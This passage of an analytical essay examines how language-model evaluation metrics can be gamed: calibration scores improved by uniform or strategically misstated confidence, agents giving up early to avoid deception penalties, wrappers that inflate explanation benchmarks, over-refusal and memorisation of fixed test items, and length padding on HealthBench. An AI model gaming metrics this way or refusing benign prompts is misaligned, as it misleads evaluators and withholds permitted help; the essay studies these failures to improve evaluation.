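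In all three tests in the table, every task lacks something or contains an obstacle, so an agent that announced failure at the start of each task would have a deception rate of zero. The natural metric to pair with the deception rate is how often an agent gives up on tasks it could have finished. Ordinary coding benchmarks would expose an agent that always gave up, but a completion rate alone can't distinguish an agent that stopped too early from one that tried and got the answer wrong.

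Giving up on a task differs from abstaining on a trivia question because an agent can usually find out whether the task is possible. It can try the tool, read the error message, try another route and then report what happened, so being honest doesn't have to mean making fewer attempts. But admitting failure takes less work than persisting, so an agent rewarded for admissions might learn to stop at the first error.

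OpenAI makes tasks impossible by disabling a tool or removing an image, so evaluators could easily run the original version of each task as well. They could then report how often a model falsely claims success on the impossible version and how often it gives up needlessly on the original. A third version, in which the tool fails once and then recovers, would test persistence more directly. A model that stopped at the first failure and said so would be reporting accurately but giving up too early.

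## Can a model look well calibrated without knowing what it knows?

The break-even rule for answering helps only a model that can judge how likely each answer is to be right. Evaluators can test that judgement by asking for a confidence level with every answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A single answer is either right or wrong, so evaluators can only check a confidence level against a group of answers. They sort the answers into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. With $N$ answers, $n_k$ of them in bin $k$,

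$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k\bigr|.$$

Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions right. Model A assigns 40% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 70% confidence to 50 answers, 35 of them right, and 10% to the other 50, 5 of them right. Both models have an ECE of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy in every bin, but B is much more useful. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, a user who keeps only B's 70% answers gains 35 points and loses 15. A's user has no way to choose between answers and does best to ignore them all.

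Accuracy and ECE are therefore a weak pair. A model can improve its ECE by learning its overall accuracy and stating that number as its confidence in every answer. The pair of scores then looks better even though the model's answers haven't changed.

### The Brier score

The Brier score does separate the two models. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

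$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B scores 0.15.

When all the answers in a bin share the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts. With $\bar a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{conf}_k-\text{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{acc}_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

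The discrimination term is large when the model's confident answers are right much more often than its less confident ones. A third model, C, shows why the split is useful. It sorts the questions as well as B does, but gives confidences of 90% and 30% where B gives 70% and 10%.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
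| B | 70% or 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 90% or 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

C has the worst ECE, but anyone who knows it is overconfident can subtract 20 points from its confidence scores and get B's. No relabelling of A's scores would do the same. Similarly, a model's refusal threshold is easy to move, but moving it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

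The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, define as one where stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $c = p$. Small changes can destroy this property. Without the squares, a model that is 70% sure would lose 0.42 on average by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

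Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by stating its true confidence in whatever answer it gives, but the rule doesn't make it give its best answer. Someone who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.19, which beats model A's 0.24 even though A is right more often. This happens because the last term of the formula is largest at 50% accuracy and falls towards zero as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. Its Brier score would also be perfect. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

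### How honest confidence can look worse

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with many yes-or-no events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows and reports each probability, while another says 50% every time.

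If the evaluator compares each distinct report with what happened, the honest forecaster has an ECE of at least one third, because every report is unique and every outcome is 0 or 1. The other forecaster's errors cancel out, so that forecaster's ECE approaches zero as the number of events grows.

Binning shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it. With 100 events and ten equal-width bins, the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 8%, against 4% for the one who always says 50%, because the honest reports fall into four bins, each with its own sampling error. Hartline and colleagues also prove that, under the standard calibration measures, a forecaster who replaces every report with the average of those reports never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes, and often gets a better one.

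Forecasters have more ways to game a calibration score if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated rounds of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that cannot happen and an event that is certain to happen. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 rounds the coin will rarely land heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 1.3%.

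A strategic forecaster gets exactly zero:

1. It reports 50% for the coin toss.
2. If the coin lands heads, it also reports 50% for the impossible event. The 50% reports now include one event that happened and one that didn't.
3. If the coin lands tails, it reports 0% for the impossible event and 50% for the certain one, which has the same effect.

In every round, the forecaster claims to be unsure about something it knows. The Brier score punishes this, rising from 0.083 to 0.167.

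### Can a calibration measure reward honesty?

The Brier score, the obvious remedy, measures more than calibration. Theorists want a calibration measure to be complete and sound as well as truthful. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is sound but not complete, because someone who correctly reports 50% for every fair coin toss scores 0.25 however long the test runs. A measure that gave everyone zero would be truthful and complete but not sound.

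Results on combining all three properties depend on whether the forecaster sees outcomes along the way (the sequential setting) or makes every forecast without feedback (the batch setting).

| Work | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024 | Sequential | A complete and sound measure that is approximately truthful |
| Hartline and colleagues, 2025 | Batch, yes-or-no outcomes | A complete and sound measure that is exactly truthful |
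| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | Batch, several possible outcomes | Exactly truthful measures, including one for confidence in the top answer |
| Gokul and colleagues, August 2026 | Sequential | Proof that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful |

Haghtalab and colleagues take a version of calibration error that replaces bins with gradually changing weights, apply it to a random subset of the events, and average over all possible subsets. In the coin example, the strategic forecaster no longer knows which past imbalances will count, so it gains little by correcting them. Honest reporting comes within a constant factor of the best possible score.

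The measure from Hartline and colleagues is simple enough to use on an ordinary benchmark. It picks a random boundary between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it. In each group it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by $N^2$ and averages over all boundaries. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size, so spreading forecasts over more bins adds more sampling noise. In Hartline and colleagues' measure, noise adds the same amount on average however the forecasts are grouped, which removes the reward for reporting the same number for every question.

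If models A and B from the earlier example faced randomly drawn questions, their expected errors on this measure would be $0.24/N$ and $0.15/N$. B correctly ranks ahead, but the difference is only 0.0009 on a test of 100 questions, and it approaches zero as the test gets longer. No complete measure of calibration can distinguish A from B on a large test, because both models are calibrated and both errors must therefore approach zero.

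Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that a truthful yes-or-no measure stops being truthful when a forecaster chooses among several answers and evaluators score only its confidence in the top one, because the forecaster can change which answer that is. The sampling noise from an answer with probability $q$ of being right is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for an even chance but 0.09 for a one-in-ten chance. A forecaster can therefore reduce the noise and score better by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, which changes the expression to $1-q^2$ and makes the most likely answer the best choice again.

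They also found that, for image classifiers, changing from 2,000 bins to 5 reversed the relationship between standard calibration error and predictive quality. Their truthful measures gave similar results with either number of bins.

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) explain their impossibility proof with an example. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. About once in a thousand times, every toss lands tails. An honest forecaster has then given heads a 50% chance ten times without it happening once, and looks badly miscalibrated. A strategic forecaster can keep saying 50% for the ten certain events and end up with a perfectly calibrated record. A complete and sound measure must prefer that record, at least on long enough sequences, so honest forecasting doesn't always get the best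 score.

This simple version assumes that the order of events doesn't affect the score, but the full proof removes that assumption. The guaranteed gain from lying is tiny because it depends on an exponentially unlikely history. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures under which honesty is extremely close to optimal, so the impossibility is a small obstacle in practice. Language model benchmarks mostly avoid it because models usually answer each question in a separate conversation and never learn whether their answers were right. Qiao and Zhao describe a more serious conflict. A complete measure that also limits how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts must sometimes score honest forecasters far worse than strategic ones, unless the true probabilities contain some random noise.

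### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration results for language models come from a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, ask each model to give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure of calibration error and writes it out as

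$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k)^2}.$$

This is the root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives extra weight to large gaps. If half the answers are in a bin with a 10-point gap and half are in a bin with a 50-point gap, ECE is 30% and the root-mean-square error is 36%.

At the launch in January 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%. Every model tested had an error above 70%. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that models confidently make things up instead of recognising their limits.

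The way they chose the questions exaggerates the problem. They kept a short-answer question only if several leading models had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did worse on average than random guessing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right, which is perfect calibration. If the examiners then ask it only the 300 questions it got wrong, it will probably repeat most of its mistakes with 70% confidence, and its calibration error will be close to 70%. Newer models had no part in the selection, so this bias may affect them less, which may explain some of the fall in calibration error since the launch.

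Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because some confident, correct answers get marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting flawed questions and answers raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. If stated confidence stayed the same, calibration error would fall by about as much, but most models would still be far too confident.

### Has calibration improved, or only accuracy?

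A model that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 85% when it gets 10% of the questions right, and 45% when it gets half of them right. The higher accuracy lowers its calibration error by 40 points, although its reported confidence hasn't changed.

Separating the two effects requires the model's average stated confidence, which most leaderboards omit. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports it for four models. For each, accuracy plus calibration error is within three points of average confidence, because the models are overconfident at nearly every confidence level. The sum is therefore a reasonable estimate of average confidence for other overconfident models, but it is too high for a model whose gap between confidence and accuracy varies a lot from bin to bin.

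The August 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 versions of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article list the scores that Scale AI, which helped create the exam, had published by each date. The last column below keeps the earlier model's estimated confidence and changes only its accuracy.

| Developer | Earlier model: accuracy, error | Later model: accuracy, error | Error expected from accuracy alone |
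|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 21.6%, 72% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46.4%, 51% | 47% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 11.5%, 71% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36.2%, 47% | 46% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 5.7%, 83% | Muse Spark: 40.6%, 50% | 48% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro: 31.6%, 49% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 44.3%, 38% | 36% |

Calibration error fell by between 11 and 33 points, and the rise in accuracy explains the entire drop. The later models did slightly worse than predicted in the last column, so their average confidence probably rose a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence seems to have averaged about 97%, while it got fewer than half of the questions right.

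OpenAI's record is less steady than the table suggests. From o1 to o3, released in April 2025, average confidence fell from 93% to 55% and calibration error from 83% to 34%. GPT-5, released that August, was more accurate than o3 but had a calibration error of 50%, which implies an average confidence of about 75%.

By December 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%, similar to the earlier pattern. The second-placed model differed from that pattern, with 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51%. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so the second-placed model must state much lower confidence. However, it could get the same calibration error by claiming about 66% confidence on every question.

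The same arithmetic affects claims that weak models are especially overconfident. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these models to people who overestimate themselves because they know too little to notice their mistakes. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* reports that, of the four models studied, Kimi K2 had an ECE of 0.726 with 23.3% accuracy, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ECE of 0.122 with 75.4% accuracy. Kimi's average confidence was therefore at most about 96%. A model that claimed 96% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of about 0.73 at Kimi's accuracy and 0.21 at Haiku's. Most of the gap in ECE could therefore come from the difference in accuracy, even if Kimi were no worse at judging its own answers.

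### Lower confidence without better judgement

Han and colleagues tested whether o3's much lower calibration error was a real advance by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and recalculating the error.

| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 42% |
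| o1 | 83% | 45% |

o3 did no better than random numbers, within the margin of error, and the other three did much worse. o3's confidence levels were spread almost evenly across the range, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. The model had improved its score mostly by sounding less sure.

They then tried GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems that all four models get about 96% right. o1 reported 100% confidence and had a calibration error of 4%, although it was among the worst calibrated models on the harder exam. o3 reported 84% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 24%. A model can therefore get a good calibration score by always being certain if the test is easy, or always being doubtful if it is hard.

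Comparing the two tests is more informative than looking at either alone. From the hard exam to the easy one, o3's accuracy rose by 76 points and its confidence by 29, while o1's accuracy rose by 88 points and its confidence by 7. Both models' confidence moved in the right direction, but by much less than their accuracy.

Evaluators could build on this by mixing easy and hard questions and calculating calibration error separately for each kind. A model with o1's accuracy that gave 52% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error on an even mixture of the two tests, but an error of 44 percentage points on each test alone. To do well on both, it would at least have to recognise which questions were hard for it.

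The missing check on discrimination matters because other measures use these scores. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of dangerous behaviour, one of which measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. If a developer trained a model to claim less confidence on every answer, and this cut its calibration error from 50% to 20%, the model's overall risk score would fall by 5 points out of 100, assuming the index uses the calibration error without rescaling it.

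*ConfidenceBench* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using the Brier score, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Among 15 models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline", which presumably means guessing at random and stating the true odds. Even a model that is right far more often than chance can do worse than that baseline. If it got 60% right while always claiming 95% confidence, it would have a worse Brier score (0.36) than random guessing among four options (0.19). Scores usually improved with model size and longer reasoning, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Two models beat the one person tested for comparison.

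### Rewarding models for stating their confidence

Because the Brier score is proper, developers could use it as a training reward, but not on its own. Suppose a model assigns its best answer a 60% chance of being right and another answer a 2% chance. If it reports those probabilities as its confidence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for the best answer and about 0.02 for the other. Training on the penalty alone would therefore teach the model to give answers it rates as almost certainly wrong and to report low confidence in them.

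Adding a point for each right answer solves this. If the model states its true confidence $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The best answer now earns 0.36 and the bad one almost nothing. Apart from a constant, this reward is the expression Lu and colleagues reached when they corrected their measure for confidence in the top answer. The reward is also higher for a model that knows which of its answers are right. Models A and B from the start of this section both have 40% accuracy, but A would average 0.16 and B 0.25.

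A proper reward only guarantees honest confidence on the kinds of question that appear in training. For instance, a model could learn to assign 20% confidence to its answers in graduate-level chemistry and 99% in school arithmetic. That would be useful and earn a good reward, but the model might still be unable to assign sensible confidence in a new subject or tell which of two chemistry answers is better. A test of transfer therefore needs to include new subjects and measure discrimination within each subject as well as average confidence.

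The evaluator also has to vary the wording of the request. When Han and colleagues added an instruction asking models to explain their confidence on GSM8K, o3 didn't supply the explanations, but it stopped giving scores below 50% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, with no change in accuracy. Its stated confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the model knows.

An evaluator can also measure confidence without asking the model to state it, by asking the same question many times and treating the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Han and colleagues note that this gave better calibration than stated confidence on SimpleQA's short factual questions. It is also harder to fake, because the model would have to change its answers rather than just a stated number. But Han and colleagues estimate that the method would take about 100 times as much computing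 on difficult reasoning questions. A model that repeats the same misconception every time would also still look certain.

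## Have both halves of a pair been gamed at once?

Researchers have deliberately gamed both halves of a pair in a benchmark for explanations of what a text classifier does. There is much less evidence that developers have done this to the pairs used to evaluate chatbots.

The demonstration concerns programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. To explain a decision, a "saliency method" highlights the words that seem to have mattered most. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked two measures of whether the highlighted words are the ones the classifier relied on. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's confidence in its chosen label when it reads the full text, $f(e)$ for its confidence when it reads only the highlighted words, and $f(x \setminus e)$ for its confidence when it reads only the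 rest. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e).$$

Good highlighting should score well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the highlighted words are enough to reach the decision and the remaining words are not. The two scores sum to at most 1, and a classifier that becomes less sure about full texts gains sufficiency but loses the same amount of comprehensiveness.

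Suppose a classifier is 70% sure that a short review is positive. It is 60% sure from the highlighted words alone and 40% sure from the rest. Sufficiency is −0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.3. Hsia and colleagues raised such scores by wrapping the classifier in a second program:

1. They made three versions of every training text: the original, the highlighted words alone, and the text without those words.
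2. They trained a detector to recognise which version it was reading and, for the two cut-up versions, which label the classifier had chosen for the full text.
3. When the detector recognises an original text, the wrapper passes it to the classifier and returns the usual answer.
4. When it recognises highlighted words, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in the classifier's label.
5. When it recognises the leftover words, the wrapper reports 0% confidence in that label.

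In the example, sufficiency rises to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7, so their sum reaches the maximum of 1. The highlighted words and the verdict on the review stay the same.

The table gives scores before and after wrapping, for film reviews and for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Attention, integrated gradients and LIME are common saliency methods.

| Method | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Questions: comprehensiveness | Questions: sufficiency |
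|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 to 0.89 | −0.11 to −0.09 | 0.05 to 0.59 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 to 0.83 | −0.08 to −0.09 | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 to 0.82 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.09 to 0.73 | 0.08 to 0.26 |

On the questions, both scores rose for every method, and LIME reached the maximum total. On the reviews, almost all of the gain was in comprehensiveness. Hsia and colleagues explain that the classifier was already 85.8% confident from the highlighted words, which left little room to raise sufficiency. The detector's mistakes probably mattered too, because sufficiency can't be negative if the wrapper always outputs 100% confidence.

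Even random highlighting, once wrapped, beat every unwrapped saliency method. The published scores for random highlighting are identical on the two datasets, so one set may be a copying error, but wrapped random highlighting also beat every unwrapped method on three other datasets.

The second measure didn't help because the two scores counterbalance each other only through $f(x)$, the confidence on full texts, and that term cancels when the scores are added. The wrapper changes only the other two terms, which evaluators obtain by giving the classifier fragments that look nothing like ordinary text. Both measures assume that the classifier treats fragments and full texts alike, so a single trick can raise both scores without any real improvement, which is the kind of shortcut described in the theory of grading.

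EVAL-X, an alternative benchmark, fixes that flaw but has another. It gives the highlighted words to a separate evaluator model that has learned to read text with words missing. It aims to catch highlighting that merely encodes the classifier's answer, and it uses two scores, accuracy and a measure of how well the evaluator ranks cases. Hsia and colleagues tried to game it by highlighting the words in each review that were most typical of the label the classifier had already chosen. With five words, the evaluator's accuracy was 77.6%, far enough below the classifier's 92.5% to reveal the trick. With ten words, it was 83.7%, and the highlighting passed on both scores.

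These were small classifiers, and the researchers built the tricks to expose flaws in the measures. They don't report that anyone had used such tricks to improve a leaderboard ranking.

### Fixed tests against new ones

The obvious way to raise both of a chatbot's scores is to fit it to the test items. A model that had memorised a public benchmark might refuse 99% of its harmful prompts and 1% of its benign ones. If it refused 84% of new harmful prompts and 16% of new benign ones, all of the same kinds and difficulty as the originals, its discrimination ($d'$) would fall from 4.7 to 2.0. Both error rates should therefore rise when a model fitted to the test items is given new prompts.

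Deniz and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare models' rankings on four fixed over-refusal tests with their rankings on the newly generated benign prompts of SSP-Bench. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The last column converts tau into the approximate share of model pairs that rank in the same order on both tests.

| Fixed test | Tau with the new prompts | Pairs in the same order |
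|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 0.596 | 80% |
| WildGuard's over-refusal prompts | 0.444 | 72% |
| OKTest | 0.377 | 69% |
| XSTest | −0.163 | 42% |

OR-Bench agrees well with the new prompts, but less well than separate batches of new prompts agree with one another (a tau of about 0.85).

The XSTest correlation is negative but small. Its p-value is 0.327, so a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about a third of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. (The running text of the SSP-Bench paper presents 0.327 as a second correlation.) With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.15. This is good evidence that XSTest doesn't rank these models as the new prompts do, but not that it ranks them in reverse order.

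Overfitting could explain this. XSTest is public and small, so a developer could easily train on it, deliberately or not. If some developers did and others didn't, the ranking would partly reflect which developers had trained on the test.

Saturation would have a similar effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on the classic over-refusal suites and found them "close to saturated". When two equally good models each answer about 98% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, chance alone typically separates their scores by about a percentage point. If most models score in that range, chance determines much of the ranking, even if nobody has trained on the test.

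The prompts also differ in kind, since XSTest mostly tests reactions to alarming vocabulary and the new ones ask about sensitive subjects. The models refused the new prompts most often on hate and discrimination and on contested history and politics. A model could handle alarming vocabulary well and still refuse too many questions about sensitive subjects. Deniz and colleagues favour this explanation, suggesting that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal.

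Results from HELM Safety, another leaderboard that includes XSTest, make it harder to dismiss the test as no longer useful. HELM Safety shares ten models with SSP-Bench, and among these, models with better XSTest scores tended to be less safe on the new harmful prompts (a tau of −0.51, p = 0.047). In SSP-Bench, the models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more benign ones, so a working over-refusal test should produce this pattern. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the choice of models or the way each leaderboard ran the test may explain some of the disagreement.

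All 24 models answered the new benign prompts at least as often as the fixed ones, and the average answer rate rose from 85.0% on the fixed tests to 91.6% on the new ones. If models had memorised the fixed prompts, they should have refused more of the new ones, so these scores fit poorly with the idea that developers have gamed both halves. However, the new prompts may be easier, which could hide some memorisation. The scores are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

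Several models did much worse on the harmful half when the prompts were new. GPT-4o's safety score fell from 97.3% on the fixed tests to 68.0%, and Gemini 3's fell from 93.1% to 55.5%. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but so would the way Deniz and colleagues chose prompts, since they favoured ones on which models disagree. The fixed safety score also includes the language checks discussed earlier, which measure something else.

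Evaluators could separate these explanations by writing new prompts with XSTest's method and matching them to the old ones for difficulty. If a model did worse on the new prompts in both the safe and the unsafe half, the most likely cause would be fitting to the old prompts.

### Prompts near the refusal boundary

Refusals can rise steeply when researchers select difficult prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* presents MORBench, a set of 8,400 such prompts in seven languages and 12 categories. The researchers first used OR-Bench's method to rewrite harmful prompts into a large pool of borderline ones. They then compared a model's internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless prompts that several models had refused, and found the direction from the first group to the second. For each category and language, they kept the 100 prompts for which rewriting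 had shifted the model's activity most nearly in that direction.

The table shows how often models refused the English prompts:

| Model | Original pool | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
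| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, before OR-Bench existed, so the tenfold rise for Llama-2-7B can't be the result of fitting that benchmark. The rise shows that an average over a large pool of prompts can hide a group that a model handles badly. The rise also depends on language, since the model refused only 16% of the Japanese prompts and 1% of the Italian ones.

MORBench is easier than at least one earlier test, OR-Bench's hard set. In a separate comparison, a Llama 2 model refused 76.5% of the hard set and 32.6% of MORBench, and a Qwen 2.5 model refused 52.3% and 25.4%. The pool in the middle column is also much easier than the hard set.

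The same study trained these two models on prompts selected by the MORBench method. The Llama model's refusals fell only from 32.6% to 31.8% on MORBench and from 76.5% to 73.8% on the hard set. So training on prompts chosen this way doesn't necessarily produce a large gain, at least with this amount and type of training. Training on the exact test items could have a much bigger effect.

### Do paraphrases change the decision?

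Rewording the test items checks for memorisation more directly, because the right decision stays the same. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two other sources and generated five variants of each. They kept the variants that were close enough in meaning, different enough in wording and still safe, which left about 10,000 prompts.

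Their results are easy to mistake for the share of decisions that flip. The "confusion rate" was 48% to 50% for two Llama 2 models and close to zero for Qwen 3 8B. It is a share of refusals, not of all prompts. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, then calculate

$$0.4 \times \text{word difference} + 0.1 \times \text{probability difference} + 0.5 \times \text{perplexity difference}.$$

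The five terms compare how the model represents the words and the probabilities it assigns to each next word and to the whole prompt. A refusal counts as confused if the terms average at least 0.75. The score is therefore highest when the model processes the refused and accepted prompts very differently. A flip between two nearly identical prompts would be a clearer contradiction but scores lower, so a low confusion rate doesn't mean that few decisions flip.

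The overall refusal rate doesn't determine the missing number either. Suppose a model refuses 4.6% of prompts, roughly Mistral 7B's rate in the study, and each original has a group of five variants. The share of groups with mixed responses is zero if the model always treats variants of the same prompt alike, 21% if refusals fall at random, and 23% if every refusal falls in a different group.

A smaller experiment gives a lower bound on actual flips. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a statement that the user was a lawyer in front of 200 requests, then reworded only the statement. Llama refused 11 requests under one wording and 12 under the other. Apertus, another small model, went from 34 refusals to 57, so at least 23 of its 200 decisions changed. Both models may have flipped on more requests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

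A model may change its answer when a prompt is reworded even if its developer didn't fit it to the test. An unreliable model would refuse some original prompts and accept their paraphrases, and do the reverse about as often, whereas one that had memorised the originals would make most of its mistakes on the paraphrases. To detect gaming of both halves, evaluators would need to reword the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, and check whether the model then answers more of the harmful ones and refuses more of the harmless ones.

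### Public and private questions

Some of the best evidence against widespread memorisation comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. The benchmark's net score, right answers minus wrong ones, combines both halves of a pair. When the company launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private sets. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than private ones.

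Models that had memorised the public answers would have scored higher on the public set than on the other, so the comparison rules out a large advantage shared by many models. It is also a fairer test than the SSP-Bench comparison, because both sets belong to the same benchmark and use the same scoring.

An average over 86 models could still hide a few exceptions. If training on the public questions had raised one model's score on them by 17 points, the average difference would have moved by only 0.2 points. Small gains are hard to see even in a single model, because the original version had about 600 public questions, few enough that luck can easily move a model's public score by 4 points.

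The comparison also doesn't rule out forms of gaming that work equally well on both sets. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar questions, or tune how readily it abstains to suit the penalty, without seeing any test item. A weakness in the grader would also raise both scores. The result concerns short factual questions, so it is weak evidence about refusal benchmarks, where most prompts are public.

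### Correcting for length

Evaluators sometimes add a counterweight after noticing how people can inflate a score. An early example is AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard from 2023 in which a language model picks the better of two replies. The judge tended to pick longer replies, so developers could raise a model's ranking by making it wordier. In 2024 its creators added a length-controlled version of the leaderboard, which estimates how often the judge would pick a model's replies if they were as long as the competing replies.

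OpenAI now corrects for length in HealthBench, its test of health advice. The test awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can "artificially increase scores" without making a model more useful or safer. For a raw score $R$ and an average reply of $L$ characters, the adjusted score is

$$R - k \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}.$$

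The penalty $k$ is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional (the version for clinicians), 2.99 on the main test, 3.92 on the hard version and 0.20 on the Consensus version. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters earn a bonus at the same rate.

GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, and its replies averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the 2,000-character threshold. At 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, the penalty is 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7.

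On the main test, the correction changes which model wins:

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 characters | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 characters | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points before the correction and trails by 1.8 after it. Whether Astra's advice is better therefore depends on whether sparing a user 500 characters of reading is worth about 3 points. That is a value judgement, as is the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

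The correction removes the benefit of padding, because another 500 characters must add at least 2.99 raw points on the main test to be worth including. It also slightly rewards empty replies. If the formula has no lower limit, an empty reply that met no criteria would get a bonus of about 12 points on the main test and 16 on the hard version, where Astra scored 36.6, so empty replies would not be a winning strategy. A developer could still raise a model's score by training it to fit more of the likely criteria into each sentence, which might make the advice harder to follow.

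### Recognising a test

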